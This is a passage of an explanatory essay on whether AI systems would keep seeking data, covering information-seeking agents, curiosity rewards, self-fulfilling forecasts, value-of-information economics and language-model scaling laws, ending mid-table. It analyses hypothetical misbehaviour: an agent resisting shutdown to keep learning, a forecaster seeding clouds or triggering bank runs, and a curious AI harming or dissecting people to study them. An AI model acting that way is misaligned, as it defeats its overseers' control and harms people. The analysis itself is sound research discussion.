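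In this literature, a trap is a situation that an agent can't get out of and in which it can learn nothing more. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to traps, and they report toy experiments in which it behaved as expected. The valve example illustrates why. Suppose a narrow pipe offers a view of the first four valves, but a robot that crawls in can never get out or see anything else. The robot would gain 2 bits on average by going in, because it would either see which of the four valves leaks or learn only that the leak is among the other four. It would gain 3 bits by staying out and making three tests.

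The agent avoids traps only because it still has something to learn. If one bit of information were left to learn, and it could be found only inside the pipe, the robot would follow the formula and go in. Being switched off is also a trap for such an agent, because it ends all observation. An information-seeking system would therefore have some reason to resist shutdown until it had learned what it could, even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

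### Curiosity as a reward

Engineers use a practical version of the same idea. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. This works badly when scores are rare. If a game gives no points until the player has found a key, crossed three rooms and opened a door, a system that acts at random may never score at all. Many researchers therefore add a curiosity bonus:

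total reward = task reward + c × curiosity bonus

The number c sets the weight given to curiosity. A simple bonus is the system's error in predicting what it will see next. This error is large in unfamiliar rooms and shrinks as they become familiar.

This bonus has the same defect as the entropy-seeking agent. If one room contains a television showing random static, the prediction error there never shrinks, so the system can get more reward by watching the screen than by looking for the key. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. In one demonstration on a simulated grid where a single tile displays random patterns, entropy-seeking agents get stuck on that tile and leave the rest unexplored, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

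Some designs therefore reward improvement in prediction. The static produces no reward, because the system can't get better at predicting it. If the system's error in a new room falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, it receives rewards of 0.1 and then 0.2. Its total reward from that room can't exceed 0.4, however long it stays. This limit is much like the one on information gain. It fails if the room keeps changing, or if the system can forget what it learned and be rewarded for learning it again.

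A curiosity bonus acts during training, and the developer can leave it out when the system goes into use. Whether the trained system still seeks new observations then depends on what it has learned. It might explore only where exploring led to a high score during training. Human curiosity about a particular question usually ends when the question is answered, but designers of machine curiosity have paid less attention to this.

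Aslanides and colleagues describe a more explicit compromise called BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that pursues rewards but sometimes stops to explore. It explores for a while whenever the value of its best plan for gaining information exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. Leike and Hutter use the fact that the share of time spent exploring also shrinks towards zero. An agent with another goal can therefore learn enough to do almost as well as possible without spending most of its life gathering data, although it may never permanently stop.

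### Exploring until something breaks

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable world, the gap between its expected reward and the best expected reward achievable from its current position shrinks to zero on average. In a world where chances of destruction keep arising, any agent that explores enough to have this guarantee will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

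The argument is roughly that, however often an action has looked dangerous or useless, there is a possible world in which it has just become the best one available. An agent guaranteed to do well in that world too can't stop testing the action. If each test carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 of them is less than 1%. The guarantee still holds after the disaster, because the agent is compared only with what it could do from its current situation. For example, a robot at the bottom of a mine shaft counts as acting optimally because every plan open to it is equally bad.

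This is compatible with the result that information-seeking agents avoid traps, because an agent can avoid a trap only if it has good reason to believe that it is one, and it would find that out by exploring. Too much caution, however, can prevent an agent from learning. In another grid demonstration, none of the squares next to AIXI is a trap, but it starts out 99% sure that they all are. It therefore never moves and never discovers its mistake.

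A system that tried everything would probably not last long enough to compete with people for resources on a large scale. But its experiments could hurt people before they destroyed it, and some tests could harm people without endangering the system. A sensible developer would give up the guarantee and have the system learn about dangerous actions from a teacher or from records.

### Systems that only predict

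Ordinary training on old records doesn't reward a predictive model for collecting data or for interfering with what it predicts, because its predictions can't change events that have already happened.

A forecasting system can come to cause harm when its forecasts affect events and its developer selects for accuracy in live use. Suppose a system publishes the probability of a bank run and depositors read it. If it announces 30%, a few depositors withdraw their money and the probability really is 30%. If it announces 99%, the panic makes the probability 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the second. A developer who tries several versions and keeps the most accurate one could therefore end up with one that causes bank runs, even if that version never planned to. A proposed "disinterested" predictor,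 which never trains on the results of its own forecasts, is meant to remove this selection pressure.

An optimiser with accuracy as its final goal could improve either by learning more about the world or by making the world easier to predict. The rainfall system might build another weather station, or it might seed clouds upwind so that rain never reached the region, and then forecast dry weather every day. It would choose whichever option took fewer resources for the same gain in accuracy. Local farmers would have good reason to object to the cloud seeding, even though the system had taken no data from anyone.

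Seeking information and minimizing prediction error are easy to confuse because both lead to better predictions at first. A system that only minimizes error would stay in a dark, silent room, where it could predict every observation perfectly, while an information-seeking agent would leave once it was sure the room was empty. An information-seeking agent would also have no use for keeping a region free of rain once it understood how to do so, because it would soon have nothing left to learn there.

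### Would a curious AI keep people?

When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one. He reasoned that a superintelligence trying to understand the universe would keep people in it because it would find humanity more interesting than no humanity. Musk has since spoken more often of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, which is a different goal, because a system can report the truth about what it knows without trying to learn more. It is unclear from outside the company how much xAI still relies on the original argument.

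Critics have raised three main objections: studying something need not preserve it, interest runs out, and simulated people might take fewer resources to study than real ones. These critics include the blogger Scott Alexander, writing in 2023, and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The formal models partly support Musk's argument about preservation. An information-seeking agent avoids actions that would stop it from learning things it otherwise could, and killing everyone would destroy a source of information it might not be able to replace. But V_information doesn't account for the welfare of whatever the agent studies, so the agent might harm its subjects to learn about them, as a naturalist will often kill a moth to learn how its wing works. The agent would also have little reason to keep eight billion people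 alive if it could learn nearly as much from a few thousand, and it might learn most by putting them in situations they would hate.

Whether the agent would lose interest in people depends on what it believes and how complicated people are. Under the universal prior, the length of the shortest description of the world limits how much the agent can learn, and a description that covers every human life and culture could be extremely long. People also keep doing new things, so the agent might still be learning from them after millions of years. But Musk compares humanity with its absence, whereas the agent would compare humanity with everything else it could study using the same land and energy. For his argument to work, people would have to remain the better source of information, which he has not shown. The entropy-seeking version is even less promising for him, because a random number generator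 would surprise the agent using fewer resources than any person could.

The objection about simulation is weaker than it looks when applied to an ideal agent, which already knows everything that follows from each of its hypotheses. Running one of them as a simulation would teach it nothing, so it would have to observe real people to find out which hypothesis was true. A real system can't work out all the consequences of its hypotheses, so it could learn a great deal from a simulation. But it would first need enough data to make the simulation accurate, and getting that data might mean watching people very closely or taking their brains apart. The critics haven't shown that accurate simulation would be possible or would take fewer resources than leaving people alive, though they don't need to if either of their other objections succeeds.

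Both sides also assume that a developer could make curiosity a system's final goal. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had learned something other than what its trainers rewarded. Similarly, training that rewards curiosity might produce a system that seeks out static, or one that explores only when exploring leads to a reward.

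## When more data stops being worth its cost

Most developers will give their systems some goal other than curiosity, and such a system has to weigh the gain from more data against its cost. Premise 3 of the argument is that the gain will keep exceeding the cost. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly the gain shrinks, which varies enormously between kinds of task.

### Repeating the same test

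Suppose the rainfall system can buy readings from several stations, each right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so an error at one station doesn't make an error at another more likely. As before, the chance of rain is 60%, and a correct forecast scores 1 point.

| Readings | Expected score | Added by the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.032 |
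| 3 | 0.896 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.031 |

The score can't exceed 1, so all the readings after the fifth can add at most 0.058 in total. But the gains don't fall at every step, since the third reading adds twice as much as the second. If the second station agrees with the first, the forecast stays the same. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel out, and the system goes back to forecasting rain, which has a 60% chance of being right. A third reading settles the disagreement and is right 80% of the time.

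This matters when each reading deducts points from the system's score. At 0.04 points per reading, the second reading isn't worth taking by itself, but the second and third together add 0.096 points and deduct 0.08. A system that looked only one reading ahead would stop at one and score 0.76 after deductions, while taking three would score 0.776. It would do better still by taking two and adding a third only if they disagreed. That plan also scores 0.896 before deductions, but it uses only 2.32 readings on average.

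### Why a little information can be worth nothing

One or two readings from the poor station, which is right only 55% of the time, are worthless because they can't change the forecast. Even if two readings both indicate a dry day, rain remains very slightly more likely (0.1215 against 0.1210). Three dry readings would change the forecast, so a set of three raises the expected score from 0.600 to 0.612.

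The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out its conditions. If the probabilities of the readings and the agent's best response to each reading both change smoothly as the quality of the readings rises from zero, then the first small improvement has a marginal value of zero. Information that is useful at some higher quality must therefore bring increasing returns somewhere between zero and that level.

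Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and a system forecasts the probability of rain and loses the square of its error. With no reading, it forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.25. With a reading from a weather station that is right with probability 0.5 + d, its expected loss is 0.25 − d². A station that is right 55% of the time reduces its expected loss by 0.0025, and one that is right 60% of the time reduces it by 0.01, so doubling the station's advantage over chance quadruples its value. A weak reading is worth little because it changes the forecast only slightly, and a small change to a forecast that was already the best available gains almost nothing.

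The result has exceptions. If rain and dry weather are equally likely and the system must pick one, even the poor station immediately adds 0.05 points, because any evidence breaks the tie. An instrument that occasionally proves that tomorrow will be dry, and otherwise shows nothing, is also valuable from the start. If it does this before 1% of dry days, it adds 0.004 points, and doubling the percentage doubles the gain. Chade and Schlee still conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any general model.

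The answer also depends on how we measure the amount of information. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures it by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, for instance in bits. He lets the agent choose the most useful form of each amount. Marginal returns then never increase, because the agent can mix large and small amounts of information at random. The poor station supplies about 0.007 bits a day and is worth nothing. For the same daily average, the system could take a good reading on one day in 39, chosen at random, and none on the others, which would raise its average score by about 0.005 points. When Whitmeyer instead assumes that information arrives in the least useful form, a small amount is almost always worthless.

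A system that picks its own data can therefore often avoid the initial stretch where more data adds no value, while one that has to take what its developer supplies may be unable to. The second kind of system may ignore a type of data completely until the price drops below some level, then buy a great deal of it at once. Its lack of interest in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that it will never want the whole archive.

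### The stopping point

Let S be the stake, which is how much one unit of the score is worth to the system, and c the price of a sample. If V(n) is the expected score with n samples, the system should choose the n that maximises

S × V(n) − c × n

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* uses the same set-up for companies that try out a change on n users before deciding whether to adopt it. Where V is smooth and the gains shrink steadily, the best n is the point at which the marginal value of a sample equals its price:

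S × V′(n) = c

Another sample is worth more than it costs until the system reaches that n, and less afterward. S and c affect this n only through their ratio, S/c, so making data a hundred times cheaper has the same effect on demand as making the goal a hundred times more important. The size of this effect depends on what the system uses the data for.

**Estimating a quantity.** Suppose the system wants to know the average rainfall in a valley, and its loss is S times its squared error. With n independent measurements, the expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. The total loss is Sσ²/n + cn. Its slope is −Sσ²/n² + c, which is zero at

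n = σ × √(S/c)

A hundredfold rise in S/c therefore makes the system want ten times as many measurements.

**Choosing among a few options.** Demand grows far more slowly if the system only has to pick the right option from a short list. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, consider an agent that orders all its samples at once, with finitely many options and finitely many possible states of the world. They prove that for large n the marginal value of a sample is roughly proportional to ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more informative samples. Setting this equal to the price gives, to a first approximation,

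n ≈ log(S/c) / log(1/ρ)

For two states and a reading that is right with probability p, ρ is 2√(p(1 − p)), or 0.8 for the good station. The exact version of the formula doesn't cover yes-or-no readings like these, for a technical reason, but the rate of decline is the same. Even if the stake became a trillion times larger, the system would take fewer than 130 more readings.

Better samples also reduce demand when data is cheap. The poor station has a ρ of about 0.995, so at very low prices a system limited to such stations would buy roughly 44 times as many readings as one with access to good stations. Improving the quality of a system's data could be one way to reduce how much data it seeks.

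When there are more than two states, the two that are hardest to tell apart set the rate. This limits where the logarithmic result applies, because many real choices involve possibilities that are arbitrarily close together. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, study a choice between two treatments whose effects can take any value in a range. The stake is the number of patients who will eventually receive the chosen treatment, and the drawback of collecting data is that patients in the trial may get the worse one. They find that the best trial size grows with the square root of the stake.

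In one of their examples, the standard treatment works half the time, and the new one could have any success rate from 0 to 100%. If there are 100 patients in all, the trial should include 9. Their approximate formula gives 10, and for a million patients it gives 1,000. The best trial size grows only as the square root of the number of patients because nearly equal treatments take a huge number of patients to tell apart, but the choice between them hardly matters. With realistic costs, it can be best to run no trial at all when a disease has too few patients. In a worked example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, doctors should rely on existing beliefs if there are fewer than about 3,000 patients. Above that number, the best trial size again grows roughly as the square root.

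**Improving a general predictor.** A machine-learning model usually has to learn a great many things from the same data, and its error tends to fall more slowly. *Slice Tuner* (2020), which describes a method for deciding which parts of a dataset to enlarge, divides a typical learning curve into three regions. With very little data, the model can only guess. Then comes a long stretch in which the error follows a power law, and finally a region where more data no longer helps. A common formula for the last two is

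error(n) = A + B/nᵇ

A is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b sets how fast the rest disappears. The total loss is S(A + B/nᵇ) + cn, which is lowest at

n = (SbB/c)^(1/(1+b))

With b = 1, this is the square-root rule again. With b = 0.28, which is in the range researchers have measured for language models, a hundredfold fall in price multiplies demand by about 36. The smaller b is, the closer demand is to being proportional to S/c.

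The table compares the three formulas for the simplest case, with σ = 1 and B = 1. The figures for choosing are exact results for the good station and a 60% chance of rain.

| S/c | Choosing between rain and dry | Estimating a quantity | Improving a predictor, b = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 100 | 493 |
| 1,000,000 | 43 | 1,000 | about 18,000 |

Nobody knows b in advance. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes how people in fields such as machine translation and medicine fit a curve to a small sample and extend it to find where more labelled examples would stop being worth their cost. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that a small error in the curve can lead to an enormous error in the estimate of how much data is needed. To cut the term B/nᵇ to a tenth, a model needs about 3,700 times as much data if b is 0.28, and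 10,000 times as much if b is 0.25. An AI system planning its own purchases would face the same problem and might collect far too much by mistake.

### Why diminishing returns cut both ways

People who doubt the argument about conflict often point out that each extra piece of data adds less than the one before. In all three cases above, this limits demand at any positive price, and it limits spending too. When the price falls a hundredfold, the system buys 36 times as much data, but its spending on data falls to about 37% of what it was. If prices reflect the electricity, land and equipment that the data requires, cheaper data means the system puts less strain on other people's resources. A higher stake has the opposite effect. If S rises a hundredfold at an unchanged price, both the amount of data the system buys and its spending on data rise to 36 times what they were.

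This protection depends on the system itself bearing the cost of the data. If c is zero, a system whose error follows a power law has no stopping point, like the forecaster that got its records free. Data may be free to the system even when someone else pays for it, such as a town whose electricity bill doesn't appear in the system's utility function.

A fixed budget can have a similar effect. Suppose a company gives the rainfall system a million pounds, and the system's only goal is accuracy. Unspent money is worthless to the system, so it will spend the full million as long as more spending can improve the forecast. The budget limits its spending, but the system would still gain from a bigger one. If the company lowered the system's score for each pound spent, the system would have a reason to stop earlier.

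Unlimited stakes also remove the point at which a system should stop gathering data. If a developer told a system that accuracy took absolute priority over expense, even the smallest gain would justify any price. If utility has no maximum, the returns from more data may not even diminish. In an example adapted from Chade and Schlee, a trader chooses how much to stake on a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. A stake of *a* pays 2*a* in a good market and 2*a* − *a*² in a bad one, so a very large stake leads to either a large gain or a large loss. Before choosing, she can buy noisy measurements of the market. Her expected payoff is 2 with no measurements, 2.86 with one, 5.19 with two and 11.54 with three, and each measurement adds about 2.7 times as much as the one before. At any fixed price per measurement, she would always gain by planning to buy more.

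This happens because good evidence occasionally lets her bet an enormous amount with almost no risk. If payoffs were bounded, the gains could rise for a while but not forever. The example is artificial, but it shows why the shape of a system's utility function matters as much as the usefulness of the data.

Slow returns are a bigger problem when a system has a fixed target. If b is 0.28, each halving of the term B/nᵇ takes about 12 times as much data. A developer might think it safer to ask for a particular error rate than for the lowest possible one. Suppose the error is 0.10 + 0.5/n^0.28.

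| Target error | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 98,000 |
| 0.11 | about 1.2 million |
| 0.101 | about 4.4 billion |
| 0.10 | no amount is enough |

The remaining error A doesn't affect how much data a system collects if it weighs gains against costs, because A doesn't appear in the formula for the best n. For a system with a fixed target, A can determine whether it collects a modest dataset or searches endlessly. A may remain unknown to both the developer and the system until the system has collected a lot of data. *Slice Tuner* notes that a curve without A fits better when there is too little data to show the error levelling off. A system that relied on such a curve would predict that it could reach 0.10 and would keep collecting. To make a target safe, the developer would also have to limit what the system may spend on reaching it and let the system report failure.

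### What keeps demand alive

All these formulas assume that the system has one question to settle and that the world stays the same. If the world changes, old data loses its value. Suppose the rainfall system estimates the moisture of a field with an error variance of 1. Overnight the moisture drifts unpredictably, which raises the variance to 2. A measurement with an error variance of 2 then brings the estimate's variance back to 1. The system needs one such measurement every day to keep returning to that level, and without them its error variance would be 8 after a week. It never stops needing new data, but it may need only a small, steady supply rather than an ever-larger collection.

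New questions also add to demand. Forecasting tomorrow's rain for one town takes 25 readings at the middle price in the first table of demands, so forecasting for a thousand towns with unrelated weather takes 25,000. The logarithm limits the data for each decision, but not the number of decisions. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that a few large experiments are best when gains come mostly from ordinary improvements, but that it is better to try many ideas in small experiments when gains come mostly from rare, unpredictable successes. A system in the second situation would have little use for more data about any one idea but could always look for new ideas to test.

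Opponents can also keep a system in need of new data. Once thieves learn which payments a bank's fraud detector blocks, they change their methods, and records of the old ones become less useful. The bank then needs new records, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. If two competing systems try to predict each other, neither can reach a final answer, because each responds to what the other has learned. Cost still limits how much data they collect, but they could continue for a long time if the stakes are high.

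### What caps it

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that noise in the data limits any learner's performance, no matter how much data the source supplies. A different source can sometimes raise that limit, though not when the event is truly random. For example, if two days produce the same readings at every weather station but differ in the upper atmosphere, adding stations won't help distinguish them, but a balloon might. A system that has exhausted one kind of data may therefore turn to another, which could be more intrusive.

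In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Suppose errors double every two days and the initial error falls with the square root of the number of measurements. Looking two days further ahead with the same accuracy then takes four times as many measurements, and 20 days further takes about a million times as many. A system that has to pay for its data would stop collecting it long before that, but one told to forecast the weather on a particular day next month might try to collect every measurement it needs.

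Sotala adds that people aren't necessarily close to the limits on prediction, and he expects that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. This is a reasonable caution against dismissing premise 3 too quickly. A system might find a great deal of worthwhile data that people have never had the time or ability to use, and so stop collecting data much later than they did.

Even free data takes storage, electricity and processing time, so c is rarely exactly zero. Processing can also become harder as the collection grows. If the system has to compare every record with every other, a thousand records need about 500,000 comparisons and a million need about 500 billion. When costs rise with the square of n in this way, a hundredfold increase in the stake multiplies demand by only about 7.5 at b = 0.28, compared with 36 at a constant price. Better algorithms and cheaper computers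 weaken this limit, and it would hardly restrict a system that could run its calculations on other people's machines without paying.

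## What more training data adds to language models

Researchers have measured the benefit of additional data more thoroughly for language models than for most other AI systems. Their measurements mostly concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers collect and pay for that text, so the results help to test whether premise 3, that the gain from more data continues to exceed the cost, holds for developers.

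In pre-training, the model works through the text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about four fifths of an English word. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/2, and 2.30 if it gave each one 1/10. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its computing power.

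### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the losses of more than 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and they learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

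N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each of which the model sees once. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It isn't zero, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text they haven't read. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. The researchers concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time had trained on far too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion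 parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They didn't have the original results, so they reconstructed 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The original constants fitted these points badly and implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The errors came partly from rounding, and the original team confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early.

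| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the new constants, the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. A buyer should also respond less strongly to a fall in the price of data. If the price falls a hundredfold, demand rises by a factor of about 29 with the new b = 0.3658, compared with 36 with the old b = 0.28.

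### Doubling the data, then multiplying it by ten

Suppose a developer has a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and is considering training it again on more text. The last column of the table shows the probability a model would have to give every correct token to have the re-estimated loss.

| Training data | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants | Equivalent probability |
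|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.895 | 1.957 | 14.1% |
| 14 trillion | 1.852 | 1.931 | 14.5% |
| Unlimited | 1.779 | 1.899 | 15.0% |

With the re-estimated constants, doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.017, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 0.043. A further tenfold increase, to 140 trillion tokens, would lower it by only another 0.018. No amount of data can bring the loss below 1.899, which is 96% of the original loss. Most of that is E, and the other 0.082 would shrink only if the developer built a larger model.

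The original constants give larger gains from more data, 0.025 for the doubling and 0.068 for the tenfold increase. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Its standard error in the re-estimate is 0.03, more than the gain from doubling. Besides the price of the text, training the same model on ten times as many tokens takes ten times the computing power.

Newer measurements suggest that b isn't a universal constant. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports a value of 0.435 for models of up to 600 million parameters on a recent collection of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.23 to 0.24, based on estimates of the best loss achievable from a given dataset with unlimited computing power. Doubling the data removes about 26% of the data-related loss at the highest of these values and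 about 15% at the lowest.

The shape of the Chinchilla formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula that links the effects of model size and data differently. On one collection of training runs, the alternative had less than half the error in predicting results for larger datasets, although the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions when fitted to all the available runs. The gains from more data shrink whichever formula is right, but a developer's estimate of the gain from the next trillion tokens depends on which one it uses.

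Developers also no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model trained on far more text can serve millions of users more cheaply than a large one of the same quality. According to Kim and colleagues, developers now train such models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Wanting to save on computing can therefore lead developers to seek more data, even when each extra token adds very little.

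### Why loss is a poor measure of skill

A rise from 13.9% to 14.1% can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens reveal little about what a model can do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and training raises the model's probability of giving the right answer from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned to do sums, but its loss has fallen by only 0.0002. It could lower its loss much further by learning the standard wording of cookie notices, which has little practical use.

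Loss is still a fair guide to general quality. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on tests. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by loss alone and ran three tests of school science and practical common sense only at the end. The models with lower loss made fewer mistakes. But the relation between loss and performance varies by skill. Performance on some tasks barely changes for a long time as loss falls and then improves quickly, while on others it gets worse before it gets better.

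Skills can also keep improving as the loss nears its floor. A comment on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a post on LessWrong, describes experiments in which researchers took models that generate data and retrained them to classify it. The classifiers kept getting better even as the original models' loss approached its floor. A developer can therefore use the loss curve to predict how much more data will reduce the loss, but still has to guess what that reduction is worth, and the guess could be too high or too low by a large factor.

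### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Returns to data have always diminished in the ordinary sense that each further trillion tokens lowers the loss by less than the one before. This is hard to see on the usual graphs. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses plots from a 2020 OpenAI paper in which loss seems to fall steadily as data, model size and computing power increase. Both axes are logarithmic, so a power law looks like a straight line, even though each equal step to the right takes ten times as much data.

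AI researchers often use "diminishing returns" in a different sense. According to *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a blog post by the writer Gwern, they mean results that are worse than the known power laws predict. Gwern had made a similar point in a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. He agreed that data must have diminishing returns, but wrote that people in AI already knew this, had measured it extensively, and were using the curves to forecast and design their models.

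In the example above, the re-estimated formula predicts a loss of 1.957 after doubling the data. A developer who trains the model and gets 1.957 is seeing only the diminishing returns that the formula predicts. If the result is 1.970, the model has also done worse than predicted, perhaps because the new text is worse than the old. These two cases can be hard to tell apart from one training run, because the formula that Qin and colleagues fitted is typically off by about 4% for a run's loss, while doubling the data in the example lowers the loss by less than 1%.

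Public arguments about whether scaling is "over" often switch between the two meanings. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a study from Stanford as finding that scaling is hitting limits. This could mean that models no longer follow the predicted curves, that they still do but the next step is too expensive, or that developers can't find enough new text. Only the first would show that the formulas have failed, but the other two matter just as much for premise 3, because a developer stops buying data when the gain no longer covers the cost, whether or not the gain was predicted correctly.

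### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?*, by another Epoch AI team (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), provides the standard estimate of the supply. The team put the text on web pages that search engines index at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is too low in quality to use. They judged that a developer could train on between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates without losing much performance. After also allowing for training on the good text several times, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

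The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the stock of public human-written text was growing by at most about 10% a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a middle estimate of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to happen about a year earlier if developers train their largest models on much more text than is optimal for the training budget.

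Earlier forecasts were more alarming, and one from 2022 predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that a Stanford study based on Epoch's older estimates forecast a shortage within months, while Epoch was already revising its forecast to five or six years away. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the later estimate and mostly confirm the trend behind it. Kim and colleagues use growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold for the computing power spent on pre-training.

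One developer's use of a text doesn't leave less of it for others, so "using up" the stock of text means only that a developer has already used all of it.

Some kinds of text are scarcer than text overall. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI. Such shortages push developers towards sources outside the public web.

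The largest of these are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging services each hold on the order of a thousand trillion tokens. They write that training on this data would gravely violate users' privacy and would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. So a developer who followed the trend regardless of the harm would soon reach data that people strongly object to having used, and would gain little time by taking it.

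### Reading the same text again

A developer with too little text can train a model on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) studied this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, one model trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens once. The first model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

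Further passes over the same text are worth less and less. If r is the number of extra passes, they count as

R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

times the original text, where R is the most that unlimited repetition can add. Muennighoff and colleagues found R to be about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much fresh text as one, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times.

In later research that replaces this single value, Qin and colleagues find that R falls as the model grows and as it gets more text per parameter. The table gives the formula's results for both cases, for models with 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter. Each figure is the amount of fresh text the training is worth, as a multiple of the original text.

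| Passes | R = 15, as in 2023 | 600 million parameters, R = 4.0 | 70 billion parameters, R = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

By this estimate, training the 70-billion-parameter model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, however many times, would do no better than training it on about 2.2 trillion fresh ones. The last column is a long extrapolation, because the largest model that Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters. If they are right, Epoch's estimate of the effective stock overstates how much repeating text helps, at least for large models, and fresh text is worth more to developers than the 2023 result suggested.

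Too much repetition can also make a model overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that loss eventually rose as they added passes or parameters. The 2023 formula leaves out overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes it, and advises developers to use computing power for a larger model once repetition becomes counterproductive.

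Both teams recommend much stronger "weight decay", which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that a strong setting reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one.

### Using computing power in place of data

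With that correction, Kim and colleagues could keep improving the result by making the model larger, without adding text. They then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. This worked even better, probably because each model learns different features of the text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Usual training, with repetition and larger models | 3.75 |
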